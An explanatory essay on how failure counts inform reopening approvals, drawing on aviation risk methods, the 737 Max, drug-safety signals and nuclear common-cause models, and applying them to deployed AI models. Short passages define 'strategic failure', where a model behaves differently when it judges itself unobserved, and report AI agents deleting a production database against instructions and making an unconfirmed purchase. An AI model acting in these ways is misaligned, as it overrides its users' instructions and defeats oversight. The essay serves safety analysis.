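# Random failure statistics and shared, elicited or strategic failure in deployed AI models

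## What it means to reopen an approval, and four ways a product can fail

An approval is a decision that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, nuclear regulators approve reactors, and medicines agencies approve drugs. Companies that build advanced AI models make a similar decision about their own models before releasing them. Nobody who approves a product knows everything about it, so monitoring continues after release, with failures as the main evidence. When units fail independently and at random, the number of failures is a fairly good guide to when the approval should be reviewed. This method suits AI models poorly, for reasons that depend on what exactly was approved, what counts as one unit of an AI model, and what kind of failure has occurred.

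### What an approval claims

American aircraft rules are a good first example because they separate the approval of a design from the approval of an individual aircraft. The rules appear in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the US government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR). A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, by submitting the type design with test reports and calculations. The type design consists of drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes, plus any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the type by comparison. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must then find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any requirement it misses, and that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. In a separate airworthiness approval,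 the FAA certifies that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

Type approval applies the results of tests on a few machines to every machine built to the same drawings. This makes approval affordable, but any mistake in the drawings will be in every aircraft built to them.

Nuclear and defence engineers, among others, work with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. Reviewers start from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue them out of it. The paper includes a sketch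 for a model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective there is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. (The sketch is only an illustration, and its authors do not vouch for its soundness.)

An accepted safety case therefore claims only that the risk stays below a stated level with the specified users, kind of access and safeguards. A failure in use may count against the evidence or a step of the argument, or it may only show that someone used the model outside those conditions.

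Safety engineers disagree with much of the AI field about what a safety case should rest on. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for AI mostly rely on the developer having found nothing wrong with the model at release. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that uneventful test flights are only part of the case. They want engineers to maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. A reviewer who learns of a failure can then reopen the approval by asking which design reason failed. But if the approval rests on the absence of bad findings, one bad finding undermines the whole argument and leaves the reviewer with little else to rely on.

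### Reopening thresholds, and why regulators fix them early

A reopening threshold is a stated condition that, once met, requires the authority to re-examine an existing approval. Meeting the threshold does not withdraw the approval. After the examination, the authority may leave the approval intact, narrow it or revoke it.

The closest existing equivalent in safety cases comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, which requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) analyses these in detail. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. When it crosses the threshold, the engineers must treat the claim as false, look for the root cause and respond. They can revise the safety case or lower the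 permitted speed, and in extreme cases the operator grounds the fleet. A claim can also be false without any of its indicators crossing a threshold.

Aviation rules use both numerical and non-numerical criteria. For twin-engine aircraft permitted to fly up to three hours from a diversion airport, the certification rules in eCFR require the manufacturer to issue guidance for keeping in-flight engine shutdowns at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the world fleet and the past twelve months. Applying this criterion requires counting shutdowns and engine-hours. The rule in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) contains no number. The FAA acts when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the same condition probably exists, or will develop, in others of the same type design. It then issues a directive, a legally binding order that can demand inspections, operating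 limits or repairs. Because a directive imposes a remedy without withdrawing the type certificate, the criterion for issuing one is similar to a threshold for reopening an approval but not a pure example. Still, it shows that a regulator can write a firm criterion that a single failure may satisfy.

A change to the product can also reopen an approval. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the FAA finds a proposed change so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation. In the AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of extra training. Past those allowances, the developer must likewise prepare a new case, even if nothing has failed.

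The conditions for reopening an approval should be set in advance, partly because once a failure has occurred, the developer has revenue at stake and the regulator has its own signature on the approval, so both have a motive to treat the failure as an exception. A condition written down earlier is harder to bend. A threshold also determines what somebody has to record, which may matter as much. Manufacturers of those twin-engine aircraft normally report shutdowns and flying hours every month, and nobody could reliably reconstruct those figures after an accident if operators had not kept records. Finally, UL 4600 does not let a company rely only on indicators of harm already done, and Ratiu and colleagues explain that early-warning indicators have to trip soon enough for engineers to act before losses occur.

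Buhl and colleagues think very specific commitments may suit future AI systems badly, because people understand those systems poorly and the safeguards keep changing. Feakins and colleagues object to hardening safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case is meant to fit its context. These objections apply mainly to thresholds that dictate the outcome. A threshold that only triggers a review still leaves the outcome to judgement, but somebody has to keep checking that the right things are being monitored. For this, Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators, one of which trips when a serious loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator.

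### Units, copies, exposure and triggers

A unit is one item that can fail by itself, such as an aircraft, an engine or a pump. A fleet is all the units built to one approved design. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, measured in whatever suits the product, such as flight hours or conversations. Engine-hours suit in-flight shutdowns because only a running engine can shut down.

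An AI model's fleet consists of many copies of the same model running side by side. Training produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and the developer loads those same weights onto many computers. A copy is one running instance with its own context, which is the material it is working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the results its software tools have returned. One copy may be correcting a student's essay while another edits a hospital's database, and neither can access what the other is doing unless somebody connects them.

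Two aircraft of the same type differ slightly when they leave the factory, and they wear differently afterwards. Copies of an AI model have identical weights and do not wear. Their behaviour differs because of context and a non-negligible element of chance in how language models generate output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) the same task several times and measure how consistent the results are. A task on which an agent always succeeds or always fails scores one, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores zero. Because of chance, identical copies can behave differently in identical situations, and a defect in the weights may not show every time.

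The weights alone are too narrow a definition of an AI product's type design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that a model's behaviour shifts with its prompts, with further training and with the tools around it. They add that a company may change its model without notifying the businesses that build products on it, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. An approval for an AI product would have to name the version of the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and the safeguards to establish which copies belong to the approved fleet.

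The last term is trigger, the input or situation that turns a flaw into a failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a gas detector whose cover the installers forgot to remove. The mistake has no effect for years, until gas leaks and the detector gives no alarm. Computer scientists call a flaw dormant before it is triggered, a usage that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set down in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. A product with a clean record may have no flaw, or it may have a flaw whose trigger has not yet occurred.

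### Four kinds of failure

| Kind | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Chance strikes one unit, independently of the others | One light bulb in an office building burns out |
| Shared flaw met by chance | Every unit has the same defect, and ordinary use happens upon the trigger | Every calculator of one model gets a certain division wrong, and a shopkeeper happens to type it in |
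| Elicited failure | Someone searches for the input that makes the product fail | A thief buys a popular bicycle lock, practises at home and finds that a strip of tin opens it |
| Strategic failure | The failure depends on the system's own aims and on what it takes its situation to be | A driver keeps to the speed limit where he sees a camera and ignores it elsewhere |

When light bulbs fail at random, a building manager can't tell which one will fail next but can still predict roughly how many to order. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, distinguishes this kind of failure by the fact that individual failures can't be predicted, though their rate may be.

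A shared flaw produces what engineers call a systematic failure. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors. Replacing the shopkeeper's calculator with a new one of the same model would leave the flaw in place. According to IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

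Elicited failure also requires a flaw. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an outside cause do harm, and hold that an outside cause can do nothing without one. In elicited failure, someone searches for the trigger instead of meeting it by chance. The thief works at the lock until he finds its weak spot, and he can then use that weak spot on any lock of the same model in the city.

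Strategic failure is the least familiar of the four as a property of a product. The 2004 taxonomy includes corrupt insiders and malicious software, but places them in the system's surroundings, as intruders. In a strategic failure, the approved product itself would behave well or badly depending on its aims and its reading of the circumstances, as the driver does with the camera. Whether deployed models fail this way is an empirical question, and ordinary reliability testing will not supply much of the evidence. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, study agents under natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks and the alignment of a model's values.

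The four kinds of failure overlap. A flaw that a thief discovers is also a shared flaw, and an honest customer may stumble on it later. If a model had harmful aims, they would presumably lie in its weights and so be common to every copy, and a tester could elicit the resulting failure by staging a scene in which the model appears to be unwatched. Even random failures and shared flaws can be hard to distinguish. A reviewer with only a list of dates and places might be unable to tell worn bulbs from a bad circuit, and Lundteigen and Rausand remark that when the trigger arrives at random, one can argue that the failures are random too.

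### One harmful action in ten million sessions

Suppose reviewers have accepted a safety case for an AI agent. The agent has since handled 10 million sessions, where a session is one copy's work on one user's task, and the developer now confirms one harmful unauthorised action. Rabanser and colleagues give two real examples of unauthorised actions. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Should the reviewers reopen the approval?

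Whether one harmful session in ten million is an excellent record depends on the period covered and the severity of the harm. Ten million sessions could be a year's traffic or a week's, and the harm might be a lost file or something far worse. The rate therefore isn't directly comparable to the similar figure in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is a yearly chance of mass death from the system as a whole.

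The larger problem is that we can't tell from the count what caused the failure. If every session has the same small, independent chance of such a slip, the next ten million should look much like the last, though a single event leaves wide uncertainty about the rate. If an unusual file format set the agent off, future failures depend on how often that format turns up, and a customer who adopts it tomorrow may see the failure daily. If someone spent a month finding the words that made the agent misbehave, they can now reuse them, and ten million ordinary sessions are a poor guide to what they will do next. If the agent acted as it did because it judged that it was unobserved, the relevant comparison is with other sessions in which it made the same judgement, and nobody has counted those. Rabanser and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish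 an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

In a record of one harmful action in ten million sessions, the count of harmful actions includes only those that somebody noticed, reported and confirmed. The ten million sessions all count as exposure only if the failure could have occurred in every one of them. If the harm was a deleted database, and the agent had permission to delete anything in only 50,000 sessions, the record is one deletion in 50,000 sessions.

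An FAA official with a comparable report about an aircraft would have to establish that an unsafe condition exists and that other aircraft of the same type probably have it or will develop it. For an AI model, the second finding may follow almost immediately from the first, because every copy shares any flaw in the weights. But the flaw might equally be in the permissions that one customer gave the agent, and the reviewers cannot tell which it is from the number of sessions, however large.

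## Random failure across many units, and the thresholds built on it

Counting works best for random failure, because one rate describes the whole fleet and anyone can estimate it from the number of failures and hours of operation. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have based thresholds on such counts. These thresholds may also depend on inputs that nobody has counted. For the Boeing 737 Max, one such input was a guess about how pilots would respond.

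### From a failure rate to a count

Let λ be the chance of failure per hour, the same for a new unit as for an old one. Cut a period of t hours into m short slices. The chance of failing in any one slice is λt/m, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/m)^m. As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−λt), and the chance of at least one failure in t hours is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

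When λt is small, P is almost exactly λt, so engineers often multiply rate by time. This approximation becomes inaccurate as λt approaches 1. At λt = 1, it gives a failure probability of 100 percent, while the full formula gives 63 percent.

For a fleet, the hours simply add up. Five hundred aircraft flying 2,000 hours each accumulate a million hours, and if failures are independent and the rate is constant, it makes no difference which aircraft flew them. The expected number of failures is μ = λ × total hours, and the chance of seeing exactly k failures is

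P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Random failures in a large fleet follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how many failures occur over a very large number of tries when each has a tiny chance of failing. A fleet that expects two failures a year has a 14 percent chance of a year with none and a 9 percent chance of a year with exactly four, so one year of each is only weak evidence that the failure rate has changed. The typical scatter is the square root of the expected count, so a rate based on 100 failures has an uncertainty of about 10 percent, and a rate based on four has an uncertainty of about 50 percent.

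A record with no failures at all still limits the rate. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same failure probability p. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Set that equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the probability were any higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. So 3,000 flights without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. To support a rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, a fleet needs about 30 million hours without a failure. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a target of 1 in 10 million per year, which would take about 30 million years without a failure to demonstrate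 this way.

The FAA's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a guide to judging problems in airliners already in service, suggests a less cautious figure. For a condition that has never occurred, it divides 0.693 by the fleet's total flight hours. At that rate, the fleet would have had an even chance of no occurrences, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The result is less than a quarter of the rule-of-three bound. The FAA wants a best estimate and discourages deliberate caution throughout the calculation, because inflated risks could draw its limited staff away from other problems.

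For the AI agent with one harmful action in ten million sessions, the usual 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1.8 million. Even if all the formula's assumptions hold, the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. A cold night that freezes the same valve on thirty aircraft produces thirty failures from one event, so the counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. A clean record is also weaker evidence when the trials are not independent. If ten thousand people try the same sums on identical calculators, they learn no more about the design than one person would.

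The failure rate also has to be stable. The FAA distinguishes between early failures, which are most common in new parts, failures that occur at a constant rate, and wear-out failures, which occur in old parts. Engineers tell them apart by fitting a Weibull distribution to the ages at which parts failed and checking its shape parameter, β. A value near 1 indicates a constant rate, and a higher value indicates wear-out. The FAA uses β = 4 for fatigue cracks in aluminium, which means the failure rate grows with the cube of age. Doubling a part's age therefore multiplies its failure rate by eight, so failure counts from a young fleet badly understate the rate to expect as the fleet ages.

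Past use must also resemble future use. Engineers following the handbook calculate risk separately for groups of aircraft whose risks differ. They also calculate the higher individual risk of flights that a known condition makes more dangerous, if at least ten real future flights will meet that condition. An AI agent's users can move from essays to databases within weeks, and the hours spent on essays are then the wrong exposure for estimating the agent's failure rate.

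Finally, somebody has to notice the failures and report them. If crews report only one failure in five, 3,000 flights without a report give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. The FAA's method for fatigue cracks avoids this problem by defining failure as damage large enough to cause an accident. Most aircraft in a fleet may never have been inspected for a particular crack, but any that are still flying have not failed in that sense, so engineers can count them as survivors. This works only because a plane crash is so hard to miss. When engineers do find a crack, they add the time it would have needed to grow to accident size.

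### The FAA's risk method for airliners

The FAA had no formal method for judging in-service problems on airliners, except for engines and auxiliary power units, until it adopted TARAM in 2011. Before then it relied on engineering judgement, according to its draft policy statement accompanying the TARAM handbook, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

An analysis can begin with an accident, a badly made part or an oddity that mechanics find during maintenance. According to the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022), part of an expert review that Congress ordered after the 737 Max crashes, engineers first make a quick qualitative assessment. If the problem looks urgent, the FAA acts immediately and does the full analysis later. Otherwise engineers calculate

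fleet risk = frequency × exposure × conditional probability × severity

Frequency is how often the condition occurs, usually per flight hour. Exposure is the total number of hours the affected aircraft will fly in the period considered, calculated by multiplying hours per day by the number of aircraft and the number of days. The conditional probability is the chance that the condition leads to a defined disaster, such as an uncontrolled crash, and is usually the product of the probabilities of several steps in a causal chain. Severity is the average share of the people aboard who die in such a disaster, based on past accidents. Multiplying these four factors gives the risk in weighted events, where a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5. Multiplying that result by the number of people aboard gives expected deaths.

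The FAA works through an example with an invented airliner, the ACME 10P. A capacitor in the passenger entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about 1.04 times per million hours. The fleet has about 8.5 million hours left to fly (2.1 hours a day × 335 aircraft × 12,053 days), so engineers expect about 8.8 more short circuits. One of the nine short circuits so far burned through the capacitor's casing. The engineers assume that one burn-through in 20 starts a fire nobody can put out, and that nine in ten of those fires cause a crash. The probability that a short circuit leads to a crash is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10, or 0.005. An uncontrolled crash kills 68 percent of those aboard on average. The fleet risk, which weights each expected crash by the share of those aboard who are killed, is 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68, or about 0.03. This is above the FAA's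 guideline of 0.02.

The frequency is the firmest number in this example. It comes from a count of nine events and is known to within a factor of about two. The burn-through chance is based on one case out of nine, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 in 350 to nearly 1 in 2. The chance that a burn-through causes a fire is based on engineering judgement alone. If the engineers had assumed one fire in forty burn-throughs, the fleet risk would have been 0.015, which is under the guideline. The worksheet for the same example lists this chance as one in four, which would bring the fleet risk to 0.15.

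A design error present throughout a fleet has no frequency of its own. Engineers instead use the frequency of another event in the chain, such as a sensor failure that exposes the error, and assign conditional probabilities to the rest of the chain. The result therefore depends less on counted events and more on the engineers' understanding of what happens next.

### Guideline values that do not compel action

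The draft handbook contains these values:

| Quantity | Guideline value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life of the fleet, with no compulsory fix | 3 fatalities, or 0.02 weighted events for aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants | Helps decide whether the condition is a safety issue |
| Individual risk, with no compulsory fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Considered together with fleet risk |
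| Fleet risk while the fix is under way | 3 fatalities, or 0.02 weighted events | Limits how long the fix may take |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight | 1 fatality, or 0.0067 weighted events | Shortens the time for the first response |
| Individual risk while the fix is under way | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights above this level |
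| Individual risk while the fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | No passenger service above this level for any period |

The two units are equivalent for an aircraft with 150 occupants, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. Individual risk doesn't depend on fleet size, so a rare aircraft can't meet the guideline merely because few people fly in it. In the ACME example, the individual risk is about 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, far below its guideline, so the case for a fix rests on fleet risk.

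A guideline of 0.02 weighted events allows roughly one fatal crash for every fifty uncorrected problems at that level, if each crash would kill everyone aboard. The guideline applies to one problem at a time. The National Academies' *Improvements for the Use of TARAM Outputs* (2022) found no documented rule for adding up the risks of separate problems on one aircraft type, so a type could have many problems that each meet the guideline.

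The FAA says the values "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action", because confidence in the calculated risks varies widely and the board that decides on corrective action has to take this into account. The board can also consider matters outside the calculation. According to the National Academies reviewers, a manual from the FAA's Seattle office lists qualitative criteria, such as a single failure that could cause a catastrophe. There is no set value for grounding an aircraft. Only the head of the FAA can order a grounding, and the reviewers agreed that engineers should not have a specific threshold for it. The Columbian reported on the review and described a fleet risk above 0.02 as requiring at least an airworthiness directive, which is stricter than the draft's wording.

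These values are therefore guidelines for deciding whether to require a fix and how quickly. The FAA tells its engineers not to use the handbook to validate or invalidate an earlier certification, and an aircraft type can exceed every value in the table and still have its type certificate.

The revision does not appear to be final. In *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, a notice for makers of replacement aircraft parts, Dickstein (2025) asked members for their views on the drafts by 18 April 2025. The accompanying FAA policy statement is marked "DRAFT" in place of a date. It would cancel the 2011 policy, which presumably stands until the FAA issues the new one. The latest industry guidance, SAE's *ARP5150B Safety Assessment of Transport Airplanes in Commercial Service* (2026), describes a systematic process for the same job, which is not presented as the only one.

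### The 737 Max estimate

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators traced the dive to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software new to the Max that could push the nose down. MCAS appeared to have acted on faulty data about the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive that required airlines to tell pilots about the recovery procedure but did not mention MCAS. The FAA completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December, and FlightGlobal reported on it a year later, when a congressional committee released the document. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Max crashed after the same kind of malfunction. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the type on 13 March.

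In its December analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. It based this on 4,800 aircraft, the number it expected to fly over the life of the programme. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA also assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds.

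The Poisson formula can show how surprising the second crash should have been. The Columbian puts the fleet's life at 30 to 40 years, and Gizmodo at 30 to 45. Spreading 15.4 crashes evenly over 30 years gives 0.51 a year, or 0.21 in five months. The chance of at least one crash in five months is then 1 − e^(−0.21), or 19 percent. If the crashes are spread over 45 years instead, that chance falls to 13 percent. So far, an early crash looks like ordinary bad luck.

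But spreading the crashes evenly over the calendar overstates the chance of an early one, because most of those 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the FAA's figure would work out to 15.4 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years, or about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet of, say, 400 accumulates 167 aircraft-years in five months, so its chance of a crash in that time is about 1.8 percent. The exact number depends on how many aircraft were flying, but a few hundred would give a chance of only one or two percent.

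An event with a 2 percent chance can still happen, and one crash is not enough to establish a rate. But it can change how much we believe different estimates of the share of crews who fail to respond, because the expected number of crashes is proportional to that share. If the share had been 10 percent instead of the FAA's 1 percent, the same small fleet would have had a 16 percent chance of a crash within five months. At 50 percent, the chance would have been 59 percent. The crash is therefore about nine times as likely under the 10 percent assumption as under the FAA's, and about thirty times as likely under the 50 percent assumption. Someone with strong evidence for the 1 percent figure might still have attributed the crash to chance.

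I doubt that anyone had such evidence. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once needed a similar figure for a different TARAM analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and chose 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle value based on his own experience. In his view the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The FAA refused to discuss the Max analysis with the National Academies reviewers, so it is still unclear how it arrived at its own 1 percent. The reviewers recommended that the FAA start measuring how crews actually perform in the many situations they meet. The frequency may also have been wrong, but the pilot figure scales the whole result, and I find it much easier to doubt than a count of sensor faults.

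The handbook includes a check on such inputs, in which engineers apply the estimate to past exposure and compare the result with what happened. The Max had been in service for about a year and a half when the first one crashed. Even for a fleet of 400 flying that whole time, the expected number of crashes would have been less than 0.07, and one had occurred. The FAA could have answered that crews now had a warning they had lacked before, but then the past record could not validate the new pilot figure, which remained an untested assumption. The National Academies reviewers consider comparison with experience infeasible in most TARAM cases, especially for a new design or a rare condition, and recommend that the FAA study independent peer review. They also found that the FAA's decision guidance considered only single best estimates. If the FAA had put a realistic range around its figure for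 the Max, much of that range might have been well above 15 crashes.

Yet even the optimistic estimate of 2,921 expected deaths was nearly a thousand times the guideline value of 3. The question was how long the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing changed the software. FAA administrator Steve Dickson told CNBC that the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require the fix, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable was consistent with it.

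We can test that timetable against the draft guidelines, although the FAA wrote them years later. With the FAA's inputs, a fleet rounded to 400 aircraft would accumulate about eight expected deaths a year. Expected deaths would reach the ordinary limit of 3 in about four and a half months, and the stricter limit of 1, for preventing a second catastrophic accident, in about six weeks. The second crash came 97 days (just under 14 weeks) after the analysis. If the pilot-failure share were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, expected deaths would reach the stricter limit in between four and five days.

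By contrast, the FAA's estimate was within the guideline for individual risk: at 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, it comes to about 4 deadly crashes per 100 million flight hours, and the guideline is 1 in 10 million. The record at the time of the grounding was around two catastrophic accidents per million flights, a figure that ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* attributes to industry officials using unofficial data. If flights averaged two hours, that is 1 per million flight hours, the level at which the draft handbook advises considering urgent action. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, and the first was what prompted the analysis. Even so, a passenger relying on the December estimate would have greatly underestimated the risk of the next flight.

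Overly optimistic inputs explain the early second crash better than chance does, though chance may have affected whether it came in March or a year later. The most likely error was in the assumption about how pilots would respond, and the constant-rate formula itself was not at fault.

### Drug safety, where nobody knows the exposure

Medicines regulators, unlike those in aviation, often lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, so nobody knows what share of cases they report. The number of people who have taken the drug may also be unclear. The proportional reporting ratio avoids the need for these figures by comparing reports only with other reports.

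Take one drug and one reaction, say liver failure. Divide the number of liver-failure reports for the drug by all reports for that drug. Then do the same for all other drugs together, and divide the first share by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to liver failure, b is the number that link it to anything else, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. The number of patients cancels out because it affects a and b alike. The reporting share also cancels out if people report liver failure and other reactions to the drug equally readily.

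A widely used threshold, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more a little less than 1 time in 20. Suppose a drug has 400 reports, 8 of them of liver failure, and all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, 500 of them of liver failure. The shares are 2 percent and 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 4. Chi-squared is about 18, and the drug meets all three conditions. A newer drug with two liver failures in 100 reports has the same ratio but too few cases. The minimum of three cases prevents one or two chance reports from triggering a review of every new drug.

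The ratio can also change when the drug's actual risk has not. If a newspaper story about headaches prompts 600 extra headache reports for the first drug, its liver-failure share falls from 2 to 0.8 percent, the ratio drops to 1.6, and the drug no longer meets the threshold. A story about liver failure could have the opposite effect. Because regulators screen many thousands of pairs of drugs and reactions, some pairs will meet the threshold by chance.

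Regulators therefore draw only limited conclusions from the number. In its 2005 guidance for industry on pharmacovigilance, the US Food and Drug Administration says statistical screening of reports can find possible excesses that deserve a closer look, but warns against using it to establish that a drug caused a reaction. The European Medicines Agency likewise treats a disproportionate number of reports as a statistical association that needs clinical review. When a drug crosses the threshold, reviewers must read the case reports, and whether the drug's approval needs to change depends on what they find.

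## Common-cause failure and what one failure says about the other units

Under the Poisson model, a failure on one aircraft leaves the others as likely to fail as before. At most, it changes our estimate of a rate they all share. Nuclear engineers can't assume this independence, because reactor safety depends on redundancy. A plant has two or more pumps or generators for the same job so that the job still gets done if one fails. If whatever stopped the first pump may also have damaged the second, the spare adds much less protection than it seems to, and one failure is a reason to worry about a pump that still works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the nuclear industry have spent decades trying to estimate how likely a failure is to be shared.

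### A shared cause and a coupling factor

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several components from shared root causes. For one cause to affect several components, they also need a coupling factor, something they have in common that exposes them all to that cause. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) lists hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment as possible coupling factors.

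In one of the IAEA's examples, a pump fails because moisture has got into its control cabinet. A maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly, which did no harm until a steam leak filled the room with damp air. The bad seal is the flaw and the steam leak is the trigger. A second pump will fail the same way only if its cabinet also has a bad seal and the same steam can reach it. Operators can therefore make a shared failure less likely by weakening the coupling between the pumps, even if they can't prevent the cause. If different crews maintain the two pumps, they may make just as many mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same one on both pumps.

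Two pumps can also fail together by coincidence, as when their bearings wear out in the same week. Or one failure can cause another, as when the first pump bursts and floods the second. The IAEA doesn't count such cascades, or the loss of a power supply that both pumps need, as common-cause failures, because analysts can include these links explicitly in their model of the plant. Common-cause models cover the dependencies that the plant model leaves out. The NRC, however, includes unintended cascades in its own list of shared causes. Cascades and shared causes still need different remedies, since a wall between the pumps will stop the flood but won't correct a faulty maintenance procedure.

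A common-cause failure matters if both units are out of action during the period when the plant would need them, often 24 hours, even if they failed at different times. If two pumps corrode in the same water but fail a year apart, and the first is repaired in between, the plant never loses both.

### The beta-factor and alpha-factor models

Let Q be the probability that a unit fails, from any cause, when the plant needs it. If two units fail independently, the probability that both fail is Q².

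The beta-factor model splits Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from shared causes that disable every unit in the group, and the rest strikes each unit separately. For two units, A and B,

P(AB) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

The IAEA suggests a presumably conservative β of 0.1 for a first pass to identify which groups of components deserve closer study. The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more components because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them.

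The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu published in 1987, allows for partial losses. Analysts sort past failure events by the number of units that failed. The share of events in which one unit failed alone is a1, the share in which exactly two failed from a common cause is a2, and so on up to the size of the group. These shares add up to 1. To estimate them, analysts need only a list of failures, and they can take Q from a separate and usually larger set of data. For two units,

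P(AB) = (a1 Q)² + a2 Q

Here (a1 Q)² is the probability of a coincidence, and a2 Q is the probability of a common-cause failure. Once A has failed from a known deficiency, the NRC calculates the probability of losing B as well as

P(AB given that A failed from the deficiency) = a1 Q + a2

(Dividing the joint probability by Q would give a1² Q + a2, but the difference is negligible when a1 is close to 1.)

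Suppose each unit fails 1 time in 100, and 2 percent of failure events disable both units, so that Q = 0.01, a1 = 0.98 and a2 = 0.02. Then

P(AB) = 0.0098² + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000096 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.0003

P(AB given that A failed) = 0.0098 + 0.02 ≈ 0.03

If we assumed the units were independent, we would estimate these figures as 0.0001 and 0.01. Both estimates are about three times too low, even though 98 percent of failure events involve only one unit.

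These formulas apply when a plant tests one unit at a time and checks the other whenever it finds a failure. If 100 tests find a failure, and the other unit has also failed in two of them, 2 percent of the failures are shared. If both units instead start together on every demand, the 98 single failures are split between them, about 49 each, and the two double failures count for both. Unit A then fails about 51 times, and two of those failures, or 3.9 percent, are shared. An analyst who uses the one-at-a-time formulas in this case can understate the shared fraction by nearly half.

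Reducing Q helps a pair less when its units share causes of failure. If engineers make each unit ten times more reliable, an independent pair becomes 100 times more reliable. If a2 stays at 0.02, the pair becomes only about 14 times more reliable, because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

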